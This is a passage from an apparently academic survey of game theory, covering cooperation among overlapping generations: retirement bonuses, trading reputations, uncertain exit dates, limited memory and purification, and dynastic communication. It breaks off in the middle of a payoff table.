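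However, a small bonus may not deter cheating if the employer pays it to everyone who has always cooperated. Suppose the bonus is 1.1 and Ann cheats in round 9 of a ten-round game. Ben would still earn his bonus by cooperating in round 10, and it is worth more than the 1 he would gain by defecting, so he cooperates and Ann exploits him again. She gets 6 from the two rounds, compared with 5.1 if she had cooperated in both and collected the bonus. Under these terms, the bonus would have to be at least 10 to deter cheating. Benoît and Krishna's contract avoids this problem by rewarding people for following the agreed strategy, which includes defecting against someone who has cheated.

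In the prisoner's dilemma, players can only cooperate fully or not at all, so a bonus below 1 achieves nothing unless they can respond to each other more often. If they can adjust how much they cooperate, almost any bonus is enough. Benoît and Krishna note that rival firms in a standard model of competition could sustain collusion over many rounds with only a penny to split at the end.

To see how, suppose each of two players chooses an effort x between 0 and 1, which costs the player x² and is worth 2x to the partner. They get a final bonus of 0.01 if they keep to their agreement, and any breach ends both the effort and the prospect of a bonus. In the last round, shirking saves x², so the bonus can sustain an effort of 0.1. That makes the last round worth 0.19 to each player, so in the round before they have 0.20 to lose, which can sustain a greater effort:

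| Rounds still to come | At stake | Effort | Payoff in this round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Only the last three rounds fall short of full effort, however long the game.

Once Ann has left, an employer saves money by not paying her, and one who holds her deposit can also gain by falsely accusing her of cheating. Ben would be tempted to do the same if he held the deposit. A court can help if Ann can prove how she behaved. Otherwise she has to rely on the employer's wish to keep the remaining staff's trust, a wish that is weak if the business is about to close.

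If players have a conscience, nobody has to reward them for good behaviour. In Benoît and Krishna's game, a psychological penalty of 3 for betraying a long-standing partner is enough to sustain cooperation, even if nobody else observes the betrayal.

### Selling a good name

Owners who are about to retire have little reason to keep up quality, unless they can sell the firm's good name. Kreps (1990), in *Corporate Culture and Economic Theory*, described a seller who buys a name, trades under it for one period and can then resell it at the same price. Cheating makes the name worthless, so the seller deals honestly as long as the price is higher than the gain from cheating.

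The name works like the tokens in Samuelson's economy, which people accept because they expect the next cohort to accept them. It can also fail in the same way. Hakenes and Peitz (2006) point out in *Observable Reputation Trading* that Kreps's model has other equilibria in which the name has no value.

Tadelis (2002), in *The Market for Reputations as an Incentive Mechanism*, gave a stronger reason for names to have value by assuming that owners differ in ability. Each owner works for two periods, and young and old owners work side by side. Good owners succeed with probability P, and opportunistic owners with probability eP, where e is their effort, between 0 and 1, and c(e) is its cost. Clients pay in advance and see only the record attached to a firm's name. An owner who has failed can switch to a new name for free.

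Let Δ be the extra fee that clients pay for a name with a success behind it. A young owner who succeeds keeps the name and earns Δ more in the next period. An old owner who succeeds sells the name, and competition among buyers drives its price to Δ. Both therefore choose the effort at which

PΔ = c′(e),

where c′(e) is the cost of a little more effort. Tadelis calls these incentives "ageless". The buyer pays on the spot, so the retiring owner doesn't have to trust anyone to pay later. But the buyer has to learn how the owner's last job turned out before agreeing on a price. If bad work comes to light only years later, the owner can let quality slip and still sell the name.

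It helps if clients can't see the sale, because the market for names is then always active. If successful names were worthless and nobody bought them, each would still belong to the owner who earned it. Good owners succeed more often than opportunistic ones, so clients would pay more to a firm with such a name, and the name would be worth buying. If clients can see that a firm has changed hands, they may ignore a record that the new owner didn't earn. Tadelis notes that the market can then collapse, and old owners lose their reason to work.

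Trading names has a cost, because clients can no longer be sure that a good record belongs to the person who earned it. Take a two-period version of the model in which half the owners are good, P is 0.8, a success is worth 1 to a client and effort costs e²/2. The efficient effort is then 0.8. This table compares the opportunistic owners' effort in the first period with and without a hidden market, assuming that good and opportunistic newcomers are equally likely to buy names:

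| | Extra fee for a successful name | Effort when young | Effort when old |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sales | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Hidden sales | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The young work a little less and the old work much more. In the second period, no opportunistic owner makes any effort, because nobody will value the name later. Like pensions, the market depends on successors continuing to arrive.

Marvel and Ye (2008), in *Trademark Sales, Entry, and the Value of Reputation*, are more critical of such sales. In their model, what owners gain by selling a name when they retire exactly equals what they lose through lower fees during their careers. Because the gain comes later, owners who discount the future are worse off, except the first generation. Fewer people therefore enter the business, which is harmful if entry is already too low because it is expensive. Marvel and Ye think this may justify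 the American rule against selling a trademark separately from the business behind it. But their model treats ability as fixed and doesn't let owners choose their effort, so it leaves out the main benefit of a market for names. They acknowledge that the prospect of a sale can make owners work harder.

Hakenes and Peitz argue that a reputation can keep its value even when everyone sees the change of owner. Their example is the sale of a German doctor's practice. Privately insured patients pay higher fees and learn from experience whether their doctor is good. After a sale, they can try the new doctor and leave if the treatment is poor. A good doctor will keep more of them for longer, so good doctors bid more than bad ones for practices with many private patients. Patients know this, so they have reason to stay after a sale. One guide for doctors estimated that only 30 percent of private patients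 change practices when the owner changes.

Tadelis reaches the opposite conclusion, that good owners can't outbid opportunistic ones for good names. If only good owners bought successful names, clients would pay a lot to firms with those names, and opportunistic owners would want them even more because they are less able to build a record themselves. Which argument applies depends on how long a bad owner can profit from a name before customers notice. In Hakenes and Peitz's model, however, doctors are simply good or bad, so it shows that a reputation can survive a visible sale, but not that the prospect of a sale makes retiring doctors work harder.

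### Exit dates that nobody knows

If Ann doesn't know that period 10 is her last, she can't take advantage of it. Suppose each player survives from one period to the next with probability s, regardless of age, and a successor who knows the record takes over any empty seat. Then s works like the discount factor in the first section. Under the grim trigger, players cooperate in every period, including the one that turns out to be their last, if s is at least 1/3. If they also discount the future, δs must be at least 1/3.

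At s = 1/3, a career lasts 1.5 periods on average, yet players get 2 in every period. When careers last exactly two periods, players average only 1 per period. Although these careers are longer, cooperation is harder because players know when they will leave.

If no one replaces a partner who leaves, the partnership continues only if both survive. The condition then becomes s² ≥ 1/3, so s has to be at least 0.58.

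With random exit, nobody has to pay a departing member, but the remaining players and newcomers still need to know whether anyone has cheated. The arrangement also requires the chance of leaving to stay low. A compulsory retirement age brings back a known last period for everyone who reaches it.

A gradual decline in the chance of continuing can be just as damaging to cooperation, like the declining discount factor in the first section. If a game ends for everyone at once and the probability of another round falls towards zero, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma unravels back to the first round.

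If players can adjust their effort, cooperation may survive even as the chance of the game continuing falls. Benoît and Krishna report a result by Bernheim and Dasgupta that, under some technical conditions, cooperation requires the sum of 2⁻ᵗ ln sₜ over all periods to stay finite, where sₜ is the chance that the game continues into period t once it has reached period t − 1. The effort example shows why this chance can fall quite fast. Effort in that example depends on the square root of the stake, so a stake one hundredth as large still sustains a tenth of the effort.

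### Exit dates that only the leaver knows

People usually know they are leaving before their colleagues find out. In *Private Information about the Game Horizon*, Salmi (2024) studied a two-person partnership in which each partner learns their own exit date at the start but not the other's. The partnership ends when either partner leaves, and nobody replaces them. With the payoffs from the first section, working lowers a partner's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 3.

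Suppose the dates are independent and Ann knows that she will leave after period 10. She will shirk in that period. In period 9 she can save 1 by shirking, but then Ben will shirk in period 10. If she works instead, Ben will work in period 10 unless that is his last period too. Since he is still there in period 9, the chance that he will stay beyond period 10 is s². Working is therefore worthwhile if 3s² ≥ 1.

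This is the same condition as when neither partner knows anything. With private knowledge, the pair loses cooperation only in the last period, because Ann keeps working to preserve Ben's mistaken belief that cooperation will continue. If they knew each other's dates, both would know when the partnership would end, and they would never cooperate.

Exit dates may also coincide, for example because a major contract is ending. Let α be the probability that both partners have the same date. The trigger strategy works for some s below 1 only if

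α < (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 1/2.

If s is close to 1 and Ann is one period from leaving, she will think a shared date is more likely than she did at the start, because a shared date arrives about twice as fast as a personal one in Salmi's model. If α is 1/2, she now thinks there is only a one-in-three chance that Ben will stay on. Her expected return from working is then 3 × 1/3 = 1, which just covers the cost. If α is higher, she shirks, Ben expects this, and cooperation unravels.

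Salmi's main result is that partners can still cooperate for most of a long partnership at almost any level of correlation, as long as it isn't perfect. They do this by shirking with some probability as their exit approaches. A partner who is still working then seems less likely to be about to leave, which gives the other a reason to continue.

A simpler version of the model shows how this works. A firm is going bankrupt, and each of two colleagues has independently learned the date with probability 80 percent. An informed colleague can't expect cooperation in the last period unless the other is uninformed. The chance of that is only 20 percent, which makes one more period of work worth 0.6 and not the 1 it costs. But if informed colleagues randomize as follows, neither can gain by departing from the plan:

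| Periods left after this one | Informed colleague works | Chance that the other is uninformed | Chance that the other works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | Always | 20% | 100% |
| 2 | Half the time | 20% | 60% |
| 1 | One time in three | 33% | 56% |
| 0 | Never | 60% | 60% |

The last two columns assume that both have worked in every period so far. With one period left, an informed colleague knows that an informed partner would probably have shirked by now, so the chance that the partner is uninformed has risen to 60 percent. An uninformed colleague is willing to keep working if the chance of another period is high enough.

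If each colleague has learned the date with probability 99 percent, the randomizing lasts eight periods instead of two. This phase doesn't get longer when the firm has more time left, so most of a long partnership remains cooperative. Neyman (1999), in *Cooperation in repeated games when the number of stages is not commonly known*, had already proved that an exponentially small departure from common knowledge of the length of a repeated prisoner's dilemma can make cooperation possible.

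Salmi concludes that an organization facing major changes may do better to tell employees privately than to announce the changes publicly. Cooperation can survive even convincing rumours. In another version of the model, only Ann is leaving, and Ben has very probably heard about it. When Ben keeps working, Ann thinks it more likely that he hasn't heard, which gives her a reason to keep working too.

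This depends on each partner keeping a real chance of outlasting the other. If the partners' exit dates move closer together over time, or they gradually learn one another's plans, the unreliable stretch at the end gets longer and may take up most of the partnership. The partners also have to randomize with exactly the right probabilities, which seems hard for people in a failing firm. Salmi notes that laboratory participants in games of known length cooperate less towards the end, and that the decline starts earlier among people who have played before. That fits the theory, since experienced players are more likely to assume that their partner is also thinking about the end.

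Keeping departure dates secret is most valuable when a departure breaks up the partnership, because announcing the date would then lose the pair everything they could have gained by cooperating. If Cara is due to replace Ann, everyone can know that Ann leaves after period 10, and Ben still has reason to cooperate because he wants Cara's cooperation afterwards. In that case, announcing the dates causes a loss only in each member's last period.

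## When newcomers cannot see the past

Ben cooperates with Ann in period 10 only because Cara, who arrives in period 11, will know that he did. Real newcomers often know little about what happened before they came. In the transfer game, giving is an equilibrium when players can see every earlier choice. Bhaskar (1998), in *Informational Constraints and the Overlapping Generations Model*, found that even mild limits on what players know about the past rule out transfers in any pure-strategy equilibrium, where nobody chooses at random. This is true whether players see the last two choices or the last thousand.

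### Why the oldest choice on record is useless

Suppose each player sees only the last two choices. Gita sees what Eva and Finn did. Hugo, who follows her, sees what Finn and Gita did. Since Hugo doesn't know what Eva did, he responds to Gita the same way whether Eva gave or kept. Eva's choice therefore has no effect on what Gita can earn.

If Hugo doesn't randomize, Gita gets either 50 or 15 from giving and either 70 or 30 from keeping. These four payoffs all differ, so she strictly prefers one choice, and that choice doesn't depend on what Eva did. The same is true for everyone else, so nobody uses the older of the two choices they can see.

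But then Hugo will respond only to what Gita does, so Finn's choice doesn't affect what Gita can earn either, and she ignores it too. Once nobody responds to anything, a gift earns no reward, so everyone keeps instead of giving.

If the record holds a thousand choices, the argument takes a thousand steps. It resembles the backward induction that undoes cooperation in a game of known length, but it goes through the record instead of through time, so it doesn't need a last player.

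The theorem requires little forgetting. The version in Pei (2023), *Lecture 14*, assumes that later players never know more about a given choice than earlier ones did, and that infinitely many choices eventually disappear from view. Suppose that every tenth choice disappears after a hundred turns, while the rest stay on record forever, and that Eva's choice is one that will disappear. The last player who can see it ignores it, because the next player won't know about it. The player before that then has no reason to use it either, and so on back to Finn, who plays right after Eva. Eva therefore gains nothing by giving, so she keeps. Her predecessor knows that she will keep in any case, and so keeps too, as does everyone before.

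Nobody ever gives, because there is always a later player like Eva. Permanent records don't help, however many there are, unless the forgetting stops for good. In that case, the players after the last forgotten player could use the grim rule.

### Rewarding gifts with a coin toss

Players can get around this result by randomizing. Suppose each player sees only the previous choice and follows this rule: give after a gift, and after a keep, toss a fair coin to decide. If Finn gives, Gita will give too, and he gets 50. If he keeps, Gita gives half the time, so on average he gets

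½ × 70 + ½ × 30 = 50.

Finn is equally well off giving or keeping, so he is willing to give if Eva gave and to toss the coin if she kept. Everyone gives and gets 50. If someone keeps by mistake, on average one more player keeps before giving resumes.

Under tit-for-tat, Finn lost 20 by punishing Eva, because Gita then punished him. Here Gita is just lenient enough that punishing costs him nothing.

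Many other rules work in the same way. If players give with probability g after a gift and k after a keep, the two choices are equally good when 15 + 35g = 30 + 40k. Here are some examples:

| Chance of giving after a keep | Chance of giving after a gift | Average payoff | Share who give in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 43% | 30 | 0% |
| 25% | 71% | 40 | 47% |
| 40% | 89% | 46 | 78% |
| 50% | 100% | 50 | 100% |

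Players can sustain any average payoff between 30 and 50, so a version of the folk theorem holds even though nobody sees more than one earlier choice.

However, these equilibria are delicate. The coin has to be fair to make Eva indifferent, but Finn doesn't care how he chooses. Suppose players gave only 40 percent of the time after a keep, but still always gave after a gift. Keeping would then be worth 46, and everyone would strictly prefer to give, including Finn after Eva has kept. He would therefore no longer be willing to punish her.

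### What small private tastes do to the coin toss

People rarely toss coins to make decisions. In 1973, John Harsanyi proposed that mixed strategies describe choices that look random to others because each person acts on slight preferences that others can't see. *Purification* tests a mixed equilibrium by adding such preferences to the game and checking whether nearly the same behaviour is still an equilibrium.

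Suppose Olga and Paul choose separately between a concert and a football match. If they go to different places, they get nothing. If they meet at the concert, Olga gets 2 and Paul gets 1. If they meet at the match, Olga gets 1 and Paul gets 2. In the mixed equilibrium, each goes to their own favourite with probability two thirds.

Now each of them also gets a private bonus for choosing the concert, even if the other doesn't come. The bonus is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.1. In the new equilibrium, Olga goes to the concert unless her bonus is in the lowest 36 percent of the range, and Paul goes to the match if his is in the lowest 68 percent. Both now have a definite reason for their choice instead of tossing a coin, but the probabilities are almost the same as before. As the bonuses shrink, the probabilities approach two thirds. Harsanyi proved that this works for nearly all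 one-shot games.

It doesn't work for the transfer game. Let z be Finn's private taste for giving, somewhere between −0.1 and 0.1. If g and k are now the chances that Gita gives after his gift and after his keep, he gives when 15 + 35g + z is more than 30 + 40k, that is, when

z > 15 + 40k − 35g.

This condition does not depend on what Eva did, so Finn is just as likely to give after she has kept as after she has given. The same is true of Gita's response to Finn, so g and k must be equal, and the condition becomes z > 15 + 5k. A taste of 0.1 cannot meet it, so nobody gives.

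Olga needs only one probability, and her private tastes can produce it. Finn needs two, one for each thing Eva might have done, although his payoffs are the same in both cases. He could decide to toss a coin in one case and not the other, but his private tastes can't produce that difference because they don't change with Eva's behaviour.

Bhaskar proved that, after small disturbances of this kind, giving nothing is the only rationalizable outcome. Players reach it by being rational and expecting others to be rational, without needing to agree on an equilibrium.

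The argument makes the strong assumption that people's tastes don't depend on how their predecessor behaved. Suppose Finn's taste for giving is 0.1 lower when Eva has kept, because he resents her a little. The equations then have another solution, in which players give 98 percent of the time when their predecessor gave and 48 percent of the time when their predecessor kept. In the long run, about 96 percent of players give.

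A grudge worth 0.1 can therefore sustain cooperation when the stakes are 20, although universal keeping is also an equilibrium. This depends on the size of the grudge relative to the other variation in tastes. A grudge of only 0.01 would change the chance of giving by at most five percentage points, but cooperation requires a difference of at least about 43.

### Gifts of any size

If players can choose how much to give, they don't need to randomize. In the food example from the section on transfers, a lifetime is worth 1.41 when everyone gives half. Suppose each young person looks only at the last gift and gives just enough to bring the predecessor's lifetime value up to 1.41. If the last gift was half, the next is also half. If the last gift was nothing, the gifts that follow start small and grow, as in the pension scheme from that section.

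Any gift up to a half is now worth the same to the giver, so people are willing to give whatever the rule prescribes. But this again depends on the giver being exactly indifferent. *A Foundation for Markov Equilibria in Sequential Games with Finite Social Memory* (Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris, 2013) considers small private differences in how people value food in old age compared with food in youth. Each person then has a favourite gift, which doesn't depend on what the predecessor gave, and the transfers disappear.

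### Games in which one player moves at a time

Bhaskar and colleagues extend the result beyond pensions. In their model, only one player moves at a time. Every player except possibly one lives for a limited number of periods and observes only what happens during that life. They prove that only *Markov* equilibria survive purification. In these equilibria, players respond to the current state of the game, such as the amount of capital, but not to past behaviour that no longer affects anyone's payoff. Trigger strategies do not survive because they reward and punish such behaviour.

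Their test is also lenient, because an equilibrium passes if it survives just one sequence of ever smaller private shocks. The shocks must be independent from one period to the next and can't depend on past behaviour, so they can't represent grudges.

Longer lives are therefore not enough to restore cooperation when players take turns. Dynastic preferences are not enough either, because the theorem also covers players who care about their successors as much as about themselves but don't know what happened before they were born.

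Even a permanent player with a perfect memory may be unable to build a reputation. Suppose a chain store faces a new potential rival in every period, and each rival knows only what happened in the previous period. If a rival enters, the store can accommodate it or start a costly price war. The store would always fight if rivals entered only after an accommodation. But a rival who knew this would stay out even after an accommodation. Accommodating one rival would then not lead the next to enter, so the store would have no reason to fight.

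Randomizing also gets around this problem. The store fights half the time, which leaves rivals indifferent about entering. Rivals enter more often after an accommodation, which leaves the store indifferent about fighting. If a price war costs the store as much as it earns in a period without competition, and its discount factor is 0.9, rivals can stay out unless the store has just accommodated one, in which case they enter 56 percent of the time. But with small private shocks, rivals stop responding to what the store did last time, so the store always accommodates and rivals always enter.

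Short memories cause this failure, not the randomizing. According to Bhaskar and colleagues, the same mixed equilibrium survives purification if rivals can see the whole past. Each player's behaviour can then depend very slightly on older events, which gives earlier players a reason to take those events into account.

### When players move together

*An Anti-folk Theorem in Overlapping Generations Games with Limited Observability* (Yoon, 2001) studies a simple overlapping-generations model in which new entrants observe only recent history. Cooperation then fails in only some classes of games. The staggered prisoner's dilemma shows why the type of game matters.

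If careers last two periods, the old member always defects, so only the young member has a real choice. Cooperating lowers the young member's payoff by 1 and raises the old member's by 3. This is effectively a transfer game, and limited memory rules out cooperation as before, even though the two members act at the same time.

With longer careers, there are periods when both members are supposed to cooperate. Ann, Ben and Cara can then keep up their agreement with a memory of only two periods. As before, members cooperate until their last period, when they defect. They follow this rule:

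- In the first period of an overlap, keep to the agreement if both members cooperated two periods ago and the younger one cooperated in the last period.
- In every later period of the overlap, keep to it if both cooperated in the previous period.
- Otherwise, defect.

Cara only needs to know what happened in periods 9 and 10. If someone cheated in period 7, Ann and Ben have both defected ever since, so she can see that the agreement has broken down even though she doesn't know who cheated first.

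In the transfer game, Finn alone determines what Gita sees, so he can clear the record by giving. Ben can't clear it alone here. If he cooperates while Ann defects, the record still doesn't show two people cooperating and the punishment continues, so he has no reason to try. With four-period careers and no discounting, anyone who breaks the rule loses at least 1, whatever has happened before, so small enough private tastes don't change anyone's choice.

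Bhaskar and colleagues give a similar example, in which the chain store and its rival move simultaneously. They also cite George Mailath and Wojciech Olszewski, who proved a folk theorem for repeated games with finite memory and simultaneous moves, using strategies that players strictly prefer to follow. The rule above shows that people who come and go can do something similar in the prisoner's dilemma, but it isn't a folk theorem for overlapping generations with short memories.

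Each player must choose without knowing what the other has done, but the moves don't have to happen at the same time. Two colleagues who prepare their parts of a project separately meet this condition even if one finishes a week earlier, while two who take turns covering for each other do not.

### Labels, totals and tokens

Newcomers can also do without a long record if something summarizes it for them. Suppose each player sees only a sign that reads "clean" until somebody keeps and "broken" forever afterwards. The payoffs are then the same as under the grim rule with a full record, and no player is indifferent between actions, so small tastes don't change anyone's choice.

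Bhaskar and colleagues show that a label of this kind works in the chain-store game if it summarizes the entire past, but not if it only repeats what happened last time. A one-word label can therefore work where a list of the last thousand choices fails, because the label can depend on something that happened much earlier.

A label can also follow the more forgiving defector-detector rule, under which players lose their good standing only if they keep when their predecessor is in good standing. Whoever maintains the labels can work out Finn's standing from just Eva's standing and Finn's choice. Gita then gives if Finn is in good standing and keeps if he isn't.

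Oddly, cooperation can also survive if newcomers know less. In another example by Bhaskar and colleagues, players see only how many of the last two players gave. The example carries over to the transfer game if players give when both of the last two gave, and otherwise keep. Keeping earns 30 whether both gave or neither did, while giving earns 50 if both gave and 15 if neither did.

The difficult case is a total of one. If Eva, the most recent player, kept, then Gita will see a total of at most one whatever Finn does, so he should keep. But if Eva gave and the player before her kept, a gift from Finn would bring the total to two and earn him 50. He prefers to keep as long as he thinks the chance that Eva gave is below three in seven. That belief is reasonable because the case in which Eva kept requires only one departure from the rule, while the case in which she gave requires two, including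 her own gift when the rule told her to keep.

The earlier induction fails here because Finn can't distinguish the choice Gita will also see from the one she won't. But the example depends on what he believes after an event that should never have happened. *Extensive Games with Randomly Disturbed Payoffs* (Bhaskar and Stinchcombe, 2024) uses purification to study which inferences are reasonable in such situations.

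In a 1994 working paper, *Sustaining Inter-generational Altruism When Social Memory Is Bounded*, Bhaskar suggested that money can also make up for a short memory. Suppose the first old person has a token, and the young give food only in exchange for it. If Eva refuses the trade, she will have no token to offer Finn when she is old. Finn won't give to her, because he would get no token to offer Gita. If the token is still in circulation, everyone before Finn must have given, so he doesn't need a record of what they did.

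Wiseman (2015), in *A Note on the Essentiality of Money under Limited Memory*, proved a result of this kind for people who meet at random to trade. Under two natural forms of limited memory and small private differences in production costs, people cannot trade without money, however patient they are. With money, trade approaches full efficiency as they become more patient.

Tokens and labels work only if people can't forge them. In the transfer game, if Eva kept but convinced Finn that she had given, he would give and she would get 70 instead of 30. In *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*, Pei (2025) studied players who meet random partners and can add signals to their records or remove them. If they live long enough, they almost never cooperate. If they live for an intermediate time, the result depends on how their actions interact and on whether they add signals or remove them.

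## Messages from predecessors and concern for successors

Cara can't see what happened before period 11, but Ann was there and could tell her. When players take turns, a short record can rule out cooperation, so it matters whether word of mouth can replace the missing history.

### Why a retiree would say anything

Ann has already collected her last payoff, so if she is selfish and briefing Cara would take even a minute, she leaves without briefing her.

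In the organizations that Lagunoff and Matsui study, newcomers rely on what their predecessors tell them. If communication is costly, a folk theorem holds only when people care somewhat about their successors. Suppose Ann gives Cara's payoffs a weight of w compared with her own, the message costs Ann c, and Cara gains G from it. Ann sends it if

wG ≥ c.

If w is zero, she never does. Lagunoff and Matsui prove a folk theorem for public messages when the cost is low enough or the concern for successors is strong enough.

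However, they find that altruism can also destroy cooperation that would otherwise be possible. The staggered prisoner's dilemma shows how this might happen. Suppose messages are free, and Ben defects in period 10 when he should have cooperated. Under the grim rule, if Ann reports this, Ben and Cara will defect from then on and Cara's career will be worth 0. If Ann says that all is well, they will cooperate and Cara's career will be worth 18. If Ann is selfish, she doesn't care either way, so she may as well tell the truth. But if she cares about Cara even slightly, she will say that all is well, and Ben will go unpunished.

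Ben can work this out, so he knows that nothing he does before period 11 will count against him. Periods 6 to 10 then become a five-round game with a known end, and both players defect throughout. The same happens in every later overlap. Rewarding Cara when Ann reports an offence would not help, because Ann would then accuse Ben whether or not he had cheated.

Lagunoff and Matsui's solution is a punishment that sometimes comes long after both the offender and the victim have left. Suppose the punishment for Ben's offence against Ann comes in periods 21 to 25. By then Ben's successor, Dan, has his seat, and Ann's successor, Cara, has retired. If people care only about their immediate successors, Ben still has a reason to behave, because the punishment would hurt Dan, and Ann can report him without hurting Cara. The delay is not enough by itself, because somebody has to remember the offence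 in period 21, and Cara must have a reason to pass the story on.

### Neutral historians

Anderlini and Lagunoff (2005), in *Communication in dynastic repeated games*, call Ann's kind of false report a whitewash. In their model, short-lived players care about their successors and learn about the past only from their predecessors' messages. If sending a message doesn't affect the sender's payoff and everyone reports at the same time, some ways of organizing the reports can sustain the same payoffs as full memory. With three or more reporters, newcomers can compare the reports and ignore one that contradicts the rest.

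But if a punishment would hurt everyone's successors, everyone has a reason to hide the offence. Somebody then has to act as a "neutral historian", who checks the other reports and gains nothing by favouring one version of events. If people report one after another, and each report lowers the reporter's payoff even slightly, players can sustain only equilibria of the stage game.

Anderlini and Lagunoff also consider events whose traces the current cohort can hide only by unanimous agreement. Players can then sustain only agreements that they would never all want to renegotiate. A cover-up fails if one person benefits from the punishment, as Finn does under the defector-detector rule.

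A community may not have a neutral historian. *Credible Communication in Dynastic Government* (Lagunoff 2002) models a series of governments that each serve one term and are tempted to choose a spending policy they would not want their successors to repeat. If governments learn about the past only from their predecessors, each gives in to the temptation and then misreports what it did.

An outside auditor who can verify everything at no cost solves only part of the problem. The auditor also cares about future policy, so one who shares the government's political leanings would suffer as much as the government from the punishment and won't report the offence. An auditor with opposite leanings can be credible. But if auditors and governments agree too often or too predictably, information is no longer passed on in those periods, which weakens incentives in other periods too.

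Folk theorems also hold in Kobayashi (2007), *Folk Theorems for Infinitely Repeated Games Played by Organizations with Short-Lived Members*, where the person giving the briefing stays on. Members make the decisions in the first half of their lives, then privately brief a newcomer and remain in the organization for the second half.

### Dynasties that act like one person

Under the dynastic preferences described in the first section, if each person lives for one period, the payoff of a member of dynasty i is

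Uᵢ = (1 − δ)[uᵢ(0) + δuᵢ(1) + δ²uᵢ(2) + …],

where uᵢ(0) is the member's own payoff and uᵢ(k) is the payoff of the successor k generations later. Here δ measures concern for successors instead of patience. If δ is 0.99, a player's own payoff makes up only 1 percent of the total weight.

When everyone knows the full history, such dynasties have the same equilibria as infinitely lived players. An infinitely lived player's strategy is optimal if the player can never gain by changing the action in a single period and then returning to the strategy. A dynasty member who lives for one period can make just this kind of change, and values the consequences in the same way.

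In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, the grim rule sustains cooperation among dynasties if δ is at least 1/3, just as it does among permanent players. Anderlini and colleagues point out that the equivalence holds however long people live and whenever they are replaced, provided no dynasty dies out. The last-period problem disappears because people still care about what happens after they leave.

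### Three clans with private messages

Anderlini and colleagues then remove the public record. Each player sees what everyone does during one period and sends a private message to the next member of the same dynasty. Players can also coordinate through public lotteries.

Dynasties can still sustain whatever permanent players could, because successors may believe truthful messages. But under mild conditions, if δ is close enough to 1, dynasties can sustain almost any feasible payoffs, including payoffs below the minmax level. A permanent player could always avoid such low payoffs, but a dynasty member chooses only one period's action, and later actions depend on what successors believe.

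To see how this works, suppose three clans choose in each period whether to raid, besiege or stay at home. A clan that stays at home gets 0 whatever the others do. If all three raid, each gets −1. Besieging always brings −2, and a clan that raids while the others besiege gets −3. Staying at home is clearly best in any single period, but the clans can keep raiding forever under these rules:

- Normally, everyone raids.
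- If one clan besieges instead, all three besiege until a public lottery sends them back to raiding, which has a 4 percent chance of happening after each period.
- If any clan stays at home, all three besiege forever.

Suppose δ is 0.99. The discounted payoffs from raiding forever then add up to −100. A player who stays at home saves 1 now but leaves the clan with a siege worth −198, so raiding is better.

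This requires the threat of a permanent siege to be credible. If the heirs were sure that the others would besiege forever, they would stay at home. An heir who receives the message "permanent siege" has two explanations for it, though. Someone may really have stayed at home, or the predecessor may have sent the wrong message while the other clans are still raiding. Suppose the heir gives the second explanation a 4 percent chance:

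| Heir's choice | Others besiege forever (96%) | Others still raid (4%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Besiege | −200 | −120 | −196.8 |
| Raid | −201 | −100 | −197.0 |
| Stay at home | −198 | −198 | −198.0 |

Staying at home is best if the siege is real, but disastrous if it isn't, because it would start one. Besieging is never the best choice in hindsight, but it has the best average outcome. This holds for any probability between about 2.5 and 4.7 percent.

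By the end of the period the heir has seen the others besiege and knows the truth. The heir would like to tell the next generation to stay at home, but no message has that effect. If the message is "normal", the successor will raid and get −3. If it is "permanent siege", the successor will again allow for a mistake, besiege and get −2. The second message is therefore better, and the clan repeats the same error in every generation.

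A predecessor's explanation may fail to persuade a successor, even though Anderlini and colleagues allow messages long enough to describe the whole history. The successor knows that people can make mistakes in what they say as well as in what they do, and has no independent reason to trust an unusual explanation more than the usual message. A real parent might well be more persuasive. The theorem shows only that rational successors could go on disbelieving such an explanation, not that they would.

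The same method works for other payoffs. A public lottery determines in which periods the players play a game like the clans'. In the rest, they must take whatever actions produce the desired average, and anyone who doesn't also triggers the permanent punishment.

### How many dynasties the theorems need

Anderlini and colleagues prove one theorem for three or more dynasties. It requires two patterns of behaviour, like raiding and besieging. Everyone must prefer the first pattern to the second, but once the others have switched to the second, each player must do better by switching too. Every prisoner's dilemma with at least three players meets this condition. With only two players, the construction fails because a player who receives the punishment message could end the punishment by returning to the old behaviour and telling their successor that all is normal.

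A second theorem needs at least four dynasties but covers many more games. It applies whenever the standard folk theorem gives permanent players an equilibrium in which everyone gets more than the minmax payoff. Here a public lottery occasionally triggers a harmless diversion, during which one dynasty receives the same special message that its members receive when the others are punishing them. Diversions are a regular part of play, while punishments happen only after someone has broken the rules, so an heir who receives the message is certain that it signals a diversion.

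The other dynasties behave differently during a punishment, so the heir learns the truth at the end of the period. With at least four dynasties, the heir can also tell if one of the punishers did not take part. But the next heir receives the usual message and again expects a diversion.

Anderlini and colleagues also know of two-dynasty games with payoffs below the minmax level, but they leave open whether a general theorem exists. When δ is well below 1, some of the extra equilibria can be better for everyone than anything permanent players could sustain, because harsher punishments support them.

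### Intergenerational agreement

What separates the clans from permanent players is a mismatch between the beliefs of one generation and the next. Anderlini and colleagues define *intergenerational agreement* by two conditions, which must hold after every history:

- What happens during a period doesn't change a player's beliefs about the messages the other players received at the start of it.
- A player's beliefs about the messages the others are now sending are the same as the successor's beliefs about the messages the others have received.

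The clans violate both. An heir begins the siege thinking there is a 4 percent chance that the other clans received the message "normal", and rules this out after seeing them besiege. The next heir starts again at 4 percent.

If both conditions hold, the equilibrium can give only payoffs that permanent players could also sustain, and payoffs again cannot fall below the minmax level. The first generation starts with correct beliefs because nobody has sent it a message. Under the second condition, later generations inherit these beliefs. Under the first condition, players treat an unexpected action as a new departure from the plan, not as a sign that someone received the wrong message earlier.

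Agreement also doesn't rule out any payoff that permanent players could achieve, so it identifies exactly which payoffs are new. Whether to reject the new payoffs depends on whether one finds mismatched beliefs plausible, which the mathematics can't settle.

### A war that every generation repeats

The clans' theorem requires at least three dynasties, but many conflicts have only two sides. Anderlini, Gerardi and Lagunoff (2009), in *Social Memory, Evidence, and Conflict*, study two countries, which they call France and Germany. Each leader serves for one period and cares about later leaders of the same country. The payoffs add a third action, war, to the prisoner's dilemma:

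| France / Germany | Cooperate | Defect | War |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 | −25, 1 |
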